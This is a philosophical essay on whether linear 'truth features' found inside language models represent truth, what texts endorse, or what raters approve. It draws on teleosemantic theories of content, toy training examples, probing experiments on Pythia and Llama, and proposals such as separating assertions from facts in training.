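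A truth feature that is either on or off has little structure, but its values across many statements have more. If they track truth, they should follow the rules of logic, so that "P and Q" counts as true only if both parts do. Textual endorsement fails Wright's test with negation, so a feature that always followed these rules would fit truth better than endorsement. But a consistent set of falsehoods follows them just as well. If we swap "Warsaw" and "Kraków" in everything a model represents as true, every logical relation stays the same.

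### Whether the training objective can matter

Roche and Sober define a purely probabilistic theory as one that uses a set of candidate contents and the probabilities connecting them with a state, "and nothing else". On such a theory, the training objective can affect a feature's content only by changing those probabilities, as preference training would if it made a feature fire on whatever raters like. If one model learned by predicting text and another from a proof checker, but their truth features fired on the same statements with the same probabilities, the two features would have the same content.

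Usher accepts this kind of view, arguing in his *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that statistical relations can explain misrepresentation without appeal to biological function. Dretske's account includes a little history, since the learning period determines which correlations count, but it still gives no role to what training rewarded during that period.

Changing the mix of test statements can change a feature's AUROC and, if correlations determine content, can also change what the feature represents. Suppose another feature fires on every statement that is both true and endorsed, on half of those that are only one of the two, and on none that are neither. On the 1,000 statements above, it shares 0.18 bits with truth and 0.15 with endorsement, so its content would be truth. If the mix changes to include 70 true, unendorsed statements and 50 false, endorsed ones, the two figures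 swap and the content becomes endorsement, although the network hasn't changed. Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection about animals: if content depends on how common things are, killing some bees could change what a frog's brain state represents. For a language model, the mix could come from the training texts, users' prompts or a researcher's test set, but information theory doesn't determine which is the right one.

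Williams gives a case in which the objective seems to matter even when all the correlations are the same. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone notices. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is still a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, but it is now a failure if the task is to give the right capital. Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has, and a purely informational theory does not take that history into account.

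Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding function to the theory, so that a state could represent a distant cause even if it correlates better with a near one. But they warn that if function can override the strongest correlation, it is no longer obvious that information plays any important part in determining content.

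## What a feature was selected to indicate

On the selected-effects theory, the dominant account of function in the philosophy of biology, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to keep the type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, since past hearts kept animals alive by pumping and this explains why hearts still exist. Teleosemantic theories use such functions to explain content. Roughly, they hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On these theories, training history can affect what a truth feature represents, even if all the feature's correlations stay the same.

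A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, which makes error possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin, even though that is its function. Likewise, a state with the function of indicating dogs is mistaken when a fox causes it.

But functions can be ambiguous, as Dretske noticed when he added them to his theory in 1986. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held above them leads them up into water containing oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

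### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Many of these are flies, so the frog gets fed, but it will also snap at a pellet. Philosophers disagree about whether the state in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". The answer determines whether the state misrepresents the pellet.

Ruth Millikan emphasises how an organism uses a state. The frog's visual system produces the state, and its prey-catching system, which Millikan calls the consumer, responds by shooting out the tongue. The state's content is what it had to correspond to in the past for this response to help frogs survive in the usual way. That was food, so the state means "there is food here" and is mistaken about the pellet. The state can be unreliable, as long as it matched food often enough for frogs to benefit.

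Paul Pietroski's objection to this theory uses imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it protects them in this way. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means "no snorf here" and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that the property a state represents can differ from the one that causes it.

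In Karen Neander's theory, a state represents whatever the system that produces it was selected to respond to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that the system has. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so the state means "small, dark, moving thing" and is correct about the pellet. The state can still be wrong, for example when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Neander adds a condition to exclude nearer causes, such as the light reaching the eye. The state represents the object if selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

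On David Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If I want food and a belief makes me go to the fridge, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge. Papineau at first doubted that simple animals' states have determinate contents, but in 2016 he extended the theory to them. Each state represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour it causes fulfils its function. His chapter *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The calls mean "leopard" and "eagle" because running into trees helps the monkeys survive when a leopard is near, and looking up helps when an eagle is. If the function of a frog's snap is to get food, the state that causes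 the snap means "food", as it does on Millikan's theory.

In Nicholas Shea's theory (2018), a state's content depends on the system's task and on which relation to the environment the system exploits to perform it. An outcome counts as a task if the system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if natural selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised it. If the frog's task is feeding, the content is again food. But if its task were only to hit moving specks, the state would correctly represent the pellet. Unlike Millikan's theory, Shea's doesn't require a clean division between producer and consumer. Such a division would be hard to find in a transformer, where each layer both reads the residual stream and adds to it.

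### Properties that go together

Fodor imagined a pond in which all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog there that snaps at one also snaps at the other, so its evolutionary history seems to give no reason to say that it represents one rather than the other. Millikan and Neander can still each give an answer, but their answers differ because Millikan asks what fed the frog and Neander asks what its eyes could detect.

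The problem remains even when some of the properties sometimes occur without the others. Neander describes antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Every step helped to explain the selection, so any of them could be the haemoglobin's function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to dark specks, which helped the frog catch them and get nutrients. Nicholas Agar includes all the properties in the content of the frog's state, "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez chooses "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman (2021) accepts that the frog's state has no single content, and compares this with ordinary vagueness.

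A truth feature has a similar chain behind it. A statement is true, people find this out, they write it down or approve of an answer that contains it, and the model's training score improves. All these steps can help explain why training kept the feature. Bergman's answer would be less satisfactory here because it would leave open whether the feature is wrong about Napoleon's height.

### The question for a training objective

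A small invented example shows how a score can strengthen a feature. A model answers "yes" or "no" to a series of statements, and training rewards the answer that raters approve. One feature, f, equals 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The readout multiplies f by a weight w and gives "yes" the probability σ(w·f), with σ as in logistic regression. Let y be 1 if the raters approve of "yes" and −1 if they approve of "no". The loss in each case is −ln σ(y·w·f), and gradient descent changes the weight by

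Δw = η · y · f · σ(−y·w·f),

where η is a small step size.

At the start w is 0, so each case where truth and approval agree raises w by η/2, and each case where they differ lowers it by η/2. If they agree in 95 cases and differ in 5, w rises by 45η in total. Training therefore strengthens a feature that follows truth, even though the loss depends only on approval. A feature that followed approval exactly would gain 50η.

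If the model has both features, the weight on the feature that follows truth levels off at about 1.5 while the weight on the other keeps growing, so truth affects the answers less and less. Without the 5 divergent cases, the two weights would grow equally, and the scores would favor neither feature.

For any training objective, we can ask which property of the statement explains the improvement in cases where using the feature raised the score, and what happened in the divergent cases. In the example, we can answer the first question by varying approval and truth separately. The improvement would have disappeared if the raters had approved of the opposite answer, even with the facts unchanged. If the facts had been different but the raters had still approved of the same answer, that answer would still have raised the score. Approval therefore explains the improvement directly, and truth explains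 it only to the extent that it explains the approval, as it does when the raters check facts.

Suppose now that the model has only the truth-following feature. Philosophers developed the four theories mainly for animals, and this table extends them to that feature.

| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Content of a truth-following feature rewarded for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | food | approved by raters, since this is what made the readout's response succeed |
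| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | true, if the network can be sensitive to truth at all |
| Papineau (2016) | food, if feeding is the function | approved, if winning approval is the function |
| Shea | food, if feeding is the task | approved or true, depending on which outcome is the task |

In the Millikan row, the feature errs in exactly the 5 divergent cases, where it follows the truth. It is like the kimu's brain state, which reacts to red but represents safety.

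The condition in the Neander row is hard to meet because facts reach the network only through texts and feedback. Neander's rule about means could then favour the nearer cause. If training rewarded sensitivity to truth only because it helped the model match texts or raters, that sensitivity was a means to matching them.

### Whether gradient descent selects

All of this assumes that training is a kind of selection. Neander's 1991 definition of function refers to ancestors, genotypes and natural selection, and training involves none of these. In a population of frogs, the variants that feed better leave more descendants. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single set of weights, with no competing variants. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

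Most versions of teleosemantics allow for kinds of selection besides natural selection. Papineau and Shea include learning, and Dretske includes conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if none of them reproduce. This would include a process that retains some connections in a brain and not others.

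The example with two features fits Garson's description fairly well. Both features exist from the start, and the readout comes to depend more on one of them because of how each affects the score. The description fits less well when training builds a feature gradually, because each step changes the feature itself and there may be no stable alternative that it was selected over. Gradient descent also calculates the effect of a small change without trying it, whereas evolution has to produce the variant first. However, a selected function only requires that a state's past effects explain why it is still there. A feature already in use meets this requirement, because each update depends on what the feature contributed to the output in actual training cases. Reinforcement learning is more like ordinary selection, because the model makes several attempts and training strengthens the successful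 ones.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, admit that it is "less clear" that models undergo the relevant kind of selection than that they learn. They suggest that developers' design choices could give a model functions, as they do for other artefacts. Relying on this is risky, because a theory that explains content by functions, and functions by what developers intend, explains the model's content by the content of the developers' intentions.

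They also describe two thought experiments to show how much the content of a model's states depends on its history. In one, an untrained model is given random weights that happen to match those of a trained model. They say that its states have no content, because nothing in its past determines which outputs are successes. In the other, a model goes through pretraining alone but by luck ends up with the same weights as a model that also had preference training. It lacks any content that the other model got from preference training. Since the two models would behave identically in every experiment, researchers couldn't find this difference by studying activations and would need to know how each model was trained.

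### An argument for content about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from four premises that some internal states of language models are about things outside language. They first circulated their paper in 2023 and published the final version in 2026.

1. A state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, has the function of carrying it because of past selection or learning, and is used by the system for that reason.
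2. A model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the training texts.
3. Training selects internal states by what they contribute to the output.
4. Some training selects states for contributions whose success depends on how the world is.

They defend the second premise by comparing models with people who learn through testimony. Information about the world is easy to find in a model, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. They defend that premise by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

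Their main evidence is a hypothetical case of preference training. Judges rank pairs of answers only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and a developer then applies DPO. Training keeps the states that help produce the more accurate answers, so these states have the function of tracking the relevant facts, even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

The example depends on how it describes the judges, but real judges can only rank answers by what they believe to be accurate. If they all accept a misconception, DPO raises the probability of the answer that repeats it. Truth and the judges' beliefs both explain the higher score when the judges are right, but only their beliefs explain it when they are wrong. So the example doesn't show that the states represent truth, unless truth has priority because it explains most of the judges' correct beliefs. Martínez might choose truth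 for that reason, as he chooses "fly" for the frog.

They are more cautious about pretraining. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only to predict moves in Othello. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

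That is good evidence that the network uses its record of the board. But Othello has fixed rules, so if every game in the training data is legal, the moves always determine the real position. The training data therefore has none of the divergent cases common in ordinary text, where the text is wrong about what it describes. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call their argument from fine-tuning the most straightforward. They call their argument from pretraining more tentative and say it is most plausible in formally constrained domains.

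Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to the argument from preference training. He finds it odd that "a relatively marginal procedure" could determine whether a model's states mean anything, when most of its abilities come from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since some simple animals have meaningful states. Grindrod prefers to explain what a model's outputs mean by the public language its words belong to. That could explain why "true" means true when a chatbot writes it, but not what a feature inside the network represents.

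Even if all four premises hold, it doesn't follow that a truth feature represents truth. What raters approve is also a fact about the world outside the text, so a feature that represented approval would be about the world too. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière call traditional worries about the determinacy of content misguided. This may be reasonable when the question is whether a model's states are about anything at all, but whether a feature represents truth or approval is a question about determinacy. They also suggest in their blog post that a network's contents might not match human concepts, in which case a truth feature might represent some property that usually goes along with truth, texts and ratings but has no everyday name.

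### Co-occurrence and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a different conclusion from the same kind of theory.

1. Claims that language models represent the world often rely on teleosemantics, which requires the right selection history.
2. Current models have serious difficulty meeting this requirement.
3. Features of a pretrained model therefore represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words and phrases tend to appear together.
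4. Fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their annotations of outputs.
5. A model doesn't need to represent the world to be competent about it, at least where the competence is understanding.

The third step fits the idea that a feature's content depends on whatever directly raised the score. The prediction loss depends only on which token came next, whether or not the passage is true. But truth probes also work on sentences that few texts contain, so the features they find must track something closer to textual endorsement. One can still call that a co-occurrence statistic, but in that sense the Othello position is also a statistic of the list of moves. Used this broadly, the term doesn't distinguish the paper's view from the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board.

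According to the fourth step, fine-tuning rewards statements that annotators believe. That may be right when annotators judge only accuracy. But they can also reward tact or mark down statements they know to be true, and then their scores reflect approval rather than belief.

If the fifth step is correct, it weakens a common argument for truth content. A model's success at answering factual questions would not show that it represents facts, because features for what people write or believe would often lead to the same answers.

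### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that gradient descent is real selection and asks what it selects for. Evolution tested frogs by whether they got enough to eat, whereas training tests language models by whether their text is adequate, first against other texts and then against raters' judgements. Raters do apply standards of factual accuracy, but their judgements reach the model only as a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model depends on the raters for its link to the world. In biology, the animal whose states have content is also the one that survives or dies, but in training the model is selected while the raters have the contact with the world. Arai and Tsugawa similarly argue that these models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply texts and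 feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

Cojocariu illustrates the point with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "heavy", "outside" and "storm" differently because they live with weaker gravity and no breathable air. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. He takes this to show that the model's states follow texts about a world rather than the world.

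The example shows that the model's information is out of date, not that it has no content. A map of Earth is still about Earth when someone carries it to Mars. And if the suggestion to step outside rests on a mistaken state, that state must have content. Borrowing isn't decisive either. When a trainer uses treats to teach a dog to detect explosives, the treats depend on the trainer's knowledge of where the samples are, but we would still normally say that the dog detects explosives. Cojocariu could answer that the dog smells the explosives for itself, while a text-only model has no such contact. But that objection concerns the model's inputs, so it would apply whatever training rewarded.

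Cojocariu also requires more than teleosemantics does. He holds that real grounding comes from an organism's own experience, before language, so no training on text could provide it. Someone who rejects that requirement can still accept his point that a rater's mistakes enter the training signal in the same way as the rater's knowledge. This point is weaker when no person judges the answer. A unit test runs the program, so the result depends on what the program does, although a person usually chose what to test.

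## Next-token prediction: truth or what texts say

The pretraining loss depends only on which token came next in the text, so it doesn't directly reward a model for telling true statements from false ones. Researchers still find truth features in base models. One possible reason is that falsehoods tend to appear together. A writer who has just called the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can predict the second one better. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, and they designed artificial data to test whether co-occurrence alone could produce a truth feature.

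### The gain from inferring one hidden bit

Each example in that data has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, the program that writes the examples uses the correct attribute for both subjects, and otherwise it draws both attributes at random. So one bit, true or false, applies to the whole sequence. The model never sees this bit, but once it has memorised the correct attributes, it can infer the bit from the first pair, because a random attribute is rarely correct.

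Suppose there are 512 attributes and 80% of the sequences are true. A model that ignores the first pair minimizes its loss by giving the correct final attribute a probability of just over 0.8 and dividing the rest equally among the other 511. Its average loss on that token is 2.52 bits. A model that has inferred the bit has zero loss on true sequences, because it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1. On false sequences it gives all 512 attributes equal probability, so its loss is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Since 20% of the sequences are false, its average loss is 1.80 bits, which is 0.72 bits lower than the first model's.

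As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ, which is the uncertainty about the hidden bit before the first pair. This entropy is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.08 bits at 99%. It is zero when every sequence is true, so a model trained on texts without falsehoods would save nothing in this way by separating true from false.

### How a one-layer transformer does it

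Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a transformer with a single layer and simplified attention. When it reaches the second subject, it adds up contributions from the first subject and the first attribute. Each name has its own direction in the activations. "France" adds the Paris direction and subtracts the France direction, and "Paris" does the reverse. If the two contributions are equally strong, they cancel. In the false pair "France, Rome", "Rome" instead adds the Italy direction and subtracts the Rome direction, so all four directions remain in the sum.

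A linear probe can't yet read truth from this remainder. The remainders for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris" add up to zero, and so do those for the two true pairs. Any linear probe therefore gives the two false pairs the same total score as the two true ones, so it can't separate the false pairs from the true ones.

Normalisation, a standard step in transformers, solves the problem by dividing the activation by its length. For a simplified example, suppose every activation also has a constant entry of 1, such as a marker for the token's position. After a true pair, the activation consists of this entry alone and has length 1. After a false pair, it also has the four entries of the remainder, each of size 1, so its length is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by the length leaves the constant entry at 1 after true pairs and reduces it to about 0.45 after false ones, so a probe that reads only this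 entry can separate true pairs from false ones perfectly.

The same division affects the model's predictions. The activation has a smaller norm after a true pair, so normalisation leaves a stronger signal for the second subject's memorised attribute, and the model predicts that attribute with more confidence. The readout in this small network therefore uses the difference between true and false pairs.

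Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on data in which 99% of the sequences were true. The model memorised the attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and at first it predicted the memorised attribute even after a false first pair. A linear separation between true and false emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after false pairs, which reduced its loss. The separation took longer to appear when 99.9% of the sequences were true, and it never appeared when all of them were.

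### Evidence from ordinary text and larger models

The explanation works only if falsehoods also cluster in ordinary text. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both events would be certain-false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%.

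The clustering doesn't show that mistaken claims cluster. Labelling schemes of this kind mark an event as certain-false if the article presents it as not having happened. "The two leaders did not meet" contains a certain-false event, but the sentence may well be true. The clustering could therefore come from articles that contain several denials.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which Meta's Llama 3 8B model completed sentences about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference-of-means direction at one layer tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. So earlier falsehoods do make the model predict more of them, and a truth direction seems to affect how much.

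They also tested Pythia-6.9B, a base model whose developers released copies from many points in training. They gave each copy four factual statements, with a context that was either entirely true or entirely false, and fitted a probe to tell the true contexts from the false ones.

| Training step | Statements completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
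| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

As in the small model, the separation was still improving after most of the memorising was over. But here the two phases overlapped, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation causes the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their small model therefore shows one way text prediction can produce a truth feature, but large models may well do it differently.

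### What the saving depends on

In the artificial data, "true" means only that an attribute is the one most often paired with its subject. If the program had usually paired France with Rome, the model would have memorised Rome, and its truth feature would have been low for Paris. The feature would have reduced the loss by the same amount. So the direct reason training kept this feature is that it tracks what the texts endorse, and truth is part of the explanation only where it explains what people wrote.

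On a theory like Millikan's, the feature might instead mean "this passage gives the usual answers", which is a claim about the passage and not about any one statement in it. This is because the hidden bit belongs to the whole sequence, and the readout uses it to set how far the next prediction relies on memorised attributes, which works when the passage keeps to the usual pairings. The Pythia experiment can't distinguish a feature about the passage from one about individual statements, because each of its contexts was either all true or all false. Researchers could test the difference by putting a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate passage.

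Real texts also differ from the artificial ones in a way that could help the feature track truth. Suppose that 30% of the passages on two topics come from careful writers, who are right about both, and 70% come from careless writers, who repeat a misconception about each. A model that infers the writer's group from the first claim saves 0.88 bits in predicting the second. If the careful writers also resemble encyclopedias in their other statements, the feature may group their minority claims with ordinary truths. It would then track truth better than a count of the texts making each claim. But the saving would be just as large if the minority were wrong about both topics, because the loss depends only on which claims occur together.

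### Whether internal states answer to the data

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a general argument that nothing inside a base model is a belief. They grant that its states may represent the world. Their argument concerns the standard those states have to meet, and goes roughly as follows.

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other representations are not, since there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant.
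2. The standard for a state inside a machine learning model comes from what the state contributes to the model's task.
3. The task of a base model is to match the probabilities of tokens in its training texts.
4. A state that helps with this task meets its standard, whether or not it is true.
5. So no state of a base model has truth as its standard, and none is a belief.

The argument applies even if the model predicts text by building a detailed picture of the world. A simplified and inaccurate picture might predict the texts better than an accurate one, and it would then fully serve its purpose.

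Hofweber and colleagues think the argument has force, but they limit its conclusion to models trained on text alone. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, and a camera can make a model's states respond to its surroundings. Developers could also choose training texts because they are true. In each case, truth might become part of the standard for the model's states. Hofweber and colleagues admit that feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe, and that a camera may connect it only to how things appear.

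Their third route depends on the developers' purpose. Suppose two developers train on the same true texts, but one chose them because they were true and the other chose them by accident. The resulting networks would be identical, but on this account only the first could have beliefs. Actual pretraining falls between these cases, since developers filter texts for quality partly because better texts are more often right.

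Also, the argument concerns belief, and a state can have truth conditions without being a belief. The inaccurate picture of the world in step 4 is false, so it must represent the world as being a certain way. Similarly, a truth feature could wrongly represent a misconception as true, even if this error helps to predict text and so isn't a defect in the machine. To count against the claim that the feature represents truth, the argument needs a theory on which a state's content comes from its function. On such a theory, the standard of matching the data could determine what the feature represents as well as how well it works.

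### Truth as a means to prediction

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them survive. Distinguishing true statements from false ones might likewise help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They treat the existence of such a tag as an open empirical question.

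Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a model tracks truth as a means, since they say only that truth is not the standard. But if a state's standard always came from the final goal of the process that shaped it, evolution would make reproduction, rather than truth, the standard for human beliefs. Avoiding this conclusion requires allowing that selection for a goal can also give a state the function of tracking something that serves the goal.

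However, someone who falsely believes that a river is shallow may drown, no matter how many people share the belief, whereas a model usually lowers its loss by predicting a popular falsehood. So the comparison supports truth as a feature's content only to the extent that truth helps to predict text in cases where it differs from what texts say.

Board games show how it could. The position that Othello-GPT infers from the moves is the real one as long as the game records are accurate. Suppose some records contain errors, and one begins "d3, c3, d3". The third move is illegal because d3 is already occupied, but if the first move was really c4, the other two are legal. A model trained on many such records would predict later moves better if it represented the real position instead of the one the record implies.

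The real position helps here because later moves depend on the board rather than on what the scorer wrote. Similarly, in ordinary text, a forecaster predicts a dry day and the next morning's report describes flooded streets, or a company denies that it is short of money and later articles cover its bankruptcy. A model can predict the later text better if it represents the earlier statement as false. Napoleon's height is different, because very little that people wrote afterwards depended on how tall he really was. Text prediction probably creates more pressure to represent truth separately from what texts endorse when the facts keep affecting what people write than when writers copy an old misconception from one another.

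### Random slips and consistent falsehoods

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how far prediction alone favours correct answers when the training texts contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version the errors were random slips, about 12 of them possible for each problem. In the other, every error followed a single false rule for that type of problem.

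He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong ones the program could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training texts would give the correct solution 50% of this total. Earlier researchers usually compared the correct solution with just one wrong one, which is misleading. If there are ten possible slips, a model that copies frequencies may give 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each slip. The correct solution is then more probable than any single slip, although it is no more probable than all the slips combined.

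With random slips, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference on this data. With a consistent false rule, the share in the same 86-million-parameter model was 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter. Models of a newer design with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, with shares of 54% to 57% for random slips and 49% to 51% for a consistent rule.

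With consistent errors, the models' preferences depended heavily on how often the errors appeared. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an even mixture of real and altered paragraphs, models preferred the real one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

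One false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception. The correct solution had a slightly larger share, at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He had argued that models prefer whichever set of answers is easier to compress, but withdrew that claim after his control experiments failed to support it.

These experiments measured the models' outputs, so they do not show whether a truth feature inside the network separated the correct solutions from the false ones. They do suggest that text prediction will favour truth when the mistakes in the text are independent. Such mistakes all differ, so a model can't predict them as well as it can predict the correct answer. But a popular misconception is the same wherever it appears, and a model can learn it as easily as a fact.

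TruthfulQA (2022), an older test of such misconceptions, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly. Krestnikov notes that it showed that language models reproduce common human falsehoods, which became known as imitative falsehoods. We would expect these if a model represents only what texts endorse, but they would also occur if the model represented the claim as false and the readout still produced the words that usually follow such a question.

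A current chatbot's TruthfulQA score would be weak evidence about the effects of pretraining. Chatbots have also had preference training, which can teach them to correct misconceptions. The questions and reference answers have also been public for years, so a newer base model may answer correctly because its training texts include the right answers.

### Separating "someone said it" from "it is so"

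If text prediction is a problem because it rewards what people say, developers could change the objective. The simplest change is to reward true answers, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that this need not produce honest answers, which report what the system itself represents as true. If the system is wrong about something, its honest answer is false, so training that rewards truth penalises that answer. In addition, developers can reward truth only on matters they can observe, and the system may behave differently on others.

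A more ambitious proposal, part of the Scientist AI design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is to treat "someone said p" and "p" as separate variables. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training texts, that shows only that someone wrote it. The system should determine separately whether it is true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account. Before training, software records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, with its author, place of publication and date. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025.

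The system then learns to assign probabilities to statements given all these records. For every record of the form "A wrote X", the possible explanations must include "X is true". That statement is a latent variable, which the system has to infer because no record gives its value directly. Its probability affects how well the system explains the records, so training adjusts it even in fields with few direct measurements.

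An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from counting texts. Suppose X starts with a probability of 50%, and a source asserts X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Three independent sources that assert X multiply the odds by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19, which raises the probability to 95%. If two of them copied the third, the odds rise only by a factor of 2.7, to a probability of 73%, and more copies would not raise it further. Now suppose the three sources are independent, but someone also reports a measurement whose result has a probability of 0.01 if X is true and 0.9 if it is false. The probability of X falls to 17%, even though three texts support X and only one counts against it.

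But a variable named "X is true" may not represent whether X is true. In most fields, the system is still scored on how well it explains what people wrote. A variable that tracked what careful people believe could explain their statements at least as well as one that tracked the facts, much as a human simulator can match human labels. The two variables would differ only where measurements, computations or proofs contradict what careful people believe. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn factual variables because a single fact can explain many statements from different sources. They call this an assumption that needs empirical support, and say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

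They also specify what the conversion of sources must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. Their design does not start from an existing language model, but they suggest an experiment in which researchers would continue training a pretrained model on converted records with the new objective. Researchers would fit truth probes before and after this training and test them on misconceptions that measurements contradict. The results would show whether separating assertion from fact changes what the model's truth feature tracks.

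## Preference training: truth or what raters approve

Preference training rewards whichever answer the raters choose, even if most of the training texts say something else. This could bring a model closer to the truth, because a rater can look up Napoleon's height and mark down the popular but false answer. It could also take the model further from it, because a rater may prefer a false answer that is kind or confident, or that repeats the rater's own mistake.

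### From choices to probabilities

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each answer a number r, its reward, and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If a reward model's score for response A is 1 higher than for response B, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 73%. If the score is 2 higher, the probability is 88%. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice.

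The language model then learns to give answers with high rewards while staying close to its old behaviour. In the form that Arai and Tsugawa give, training maximises

(average reward) − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_old),

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of answers before and after training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π_new/π_old) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets how much reward a change must earn to be worthwhile. If the model could take on any probabilities at all, the best ones for a given prompt would be

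π*(y) = π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective equals β ln Z − β · KL(π_new ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on the new model, and it costs nothing when π_new equals π*.

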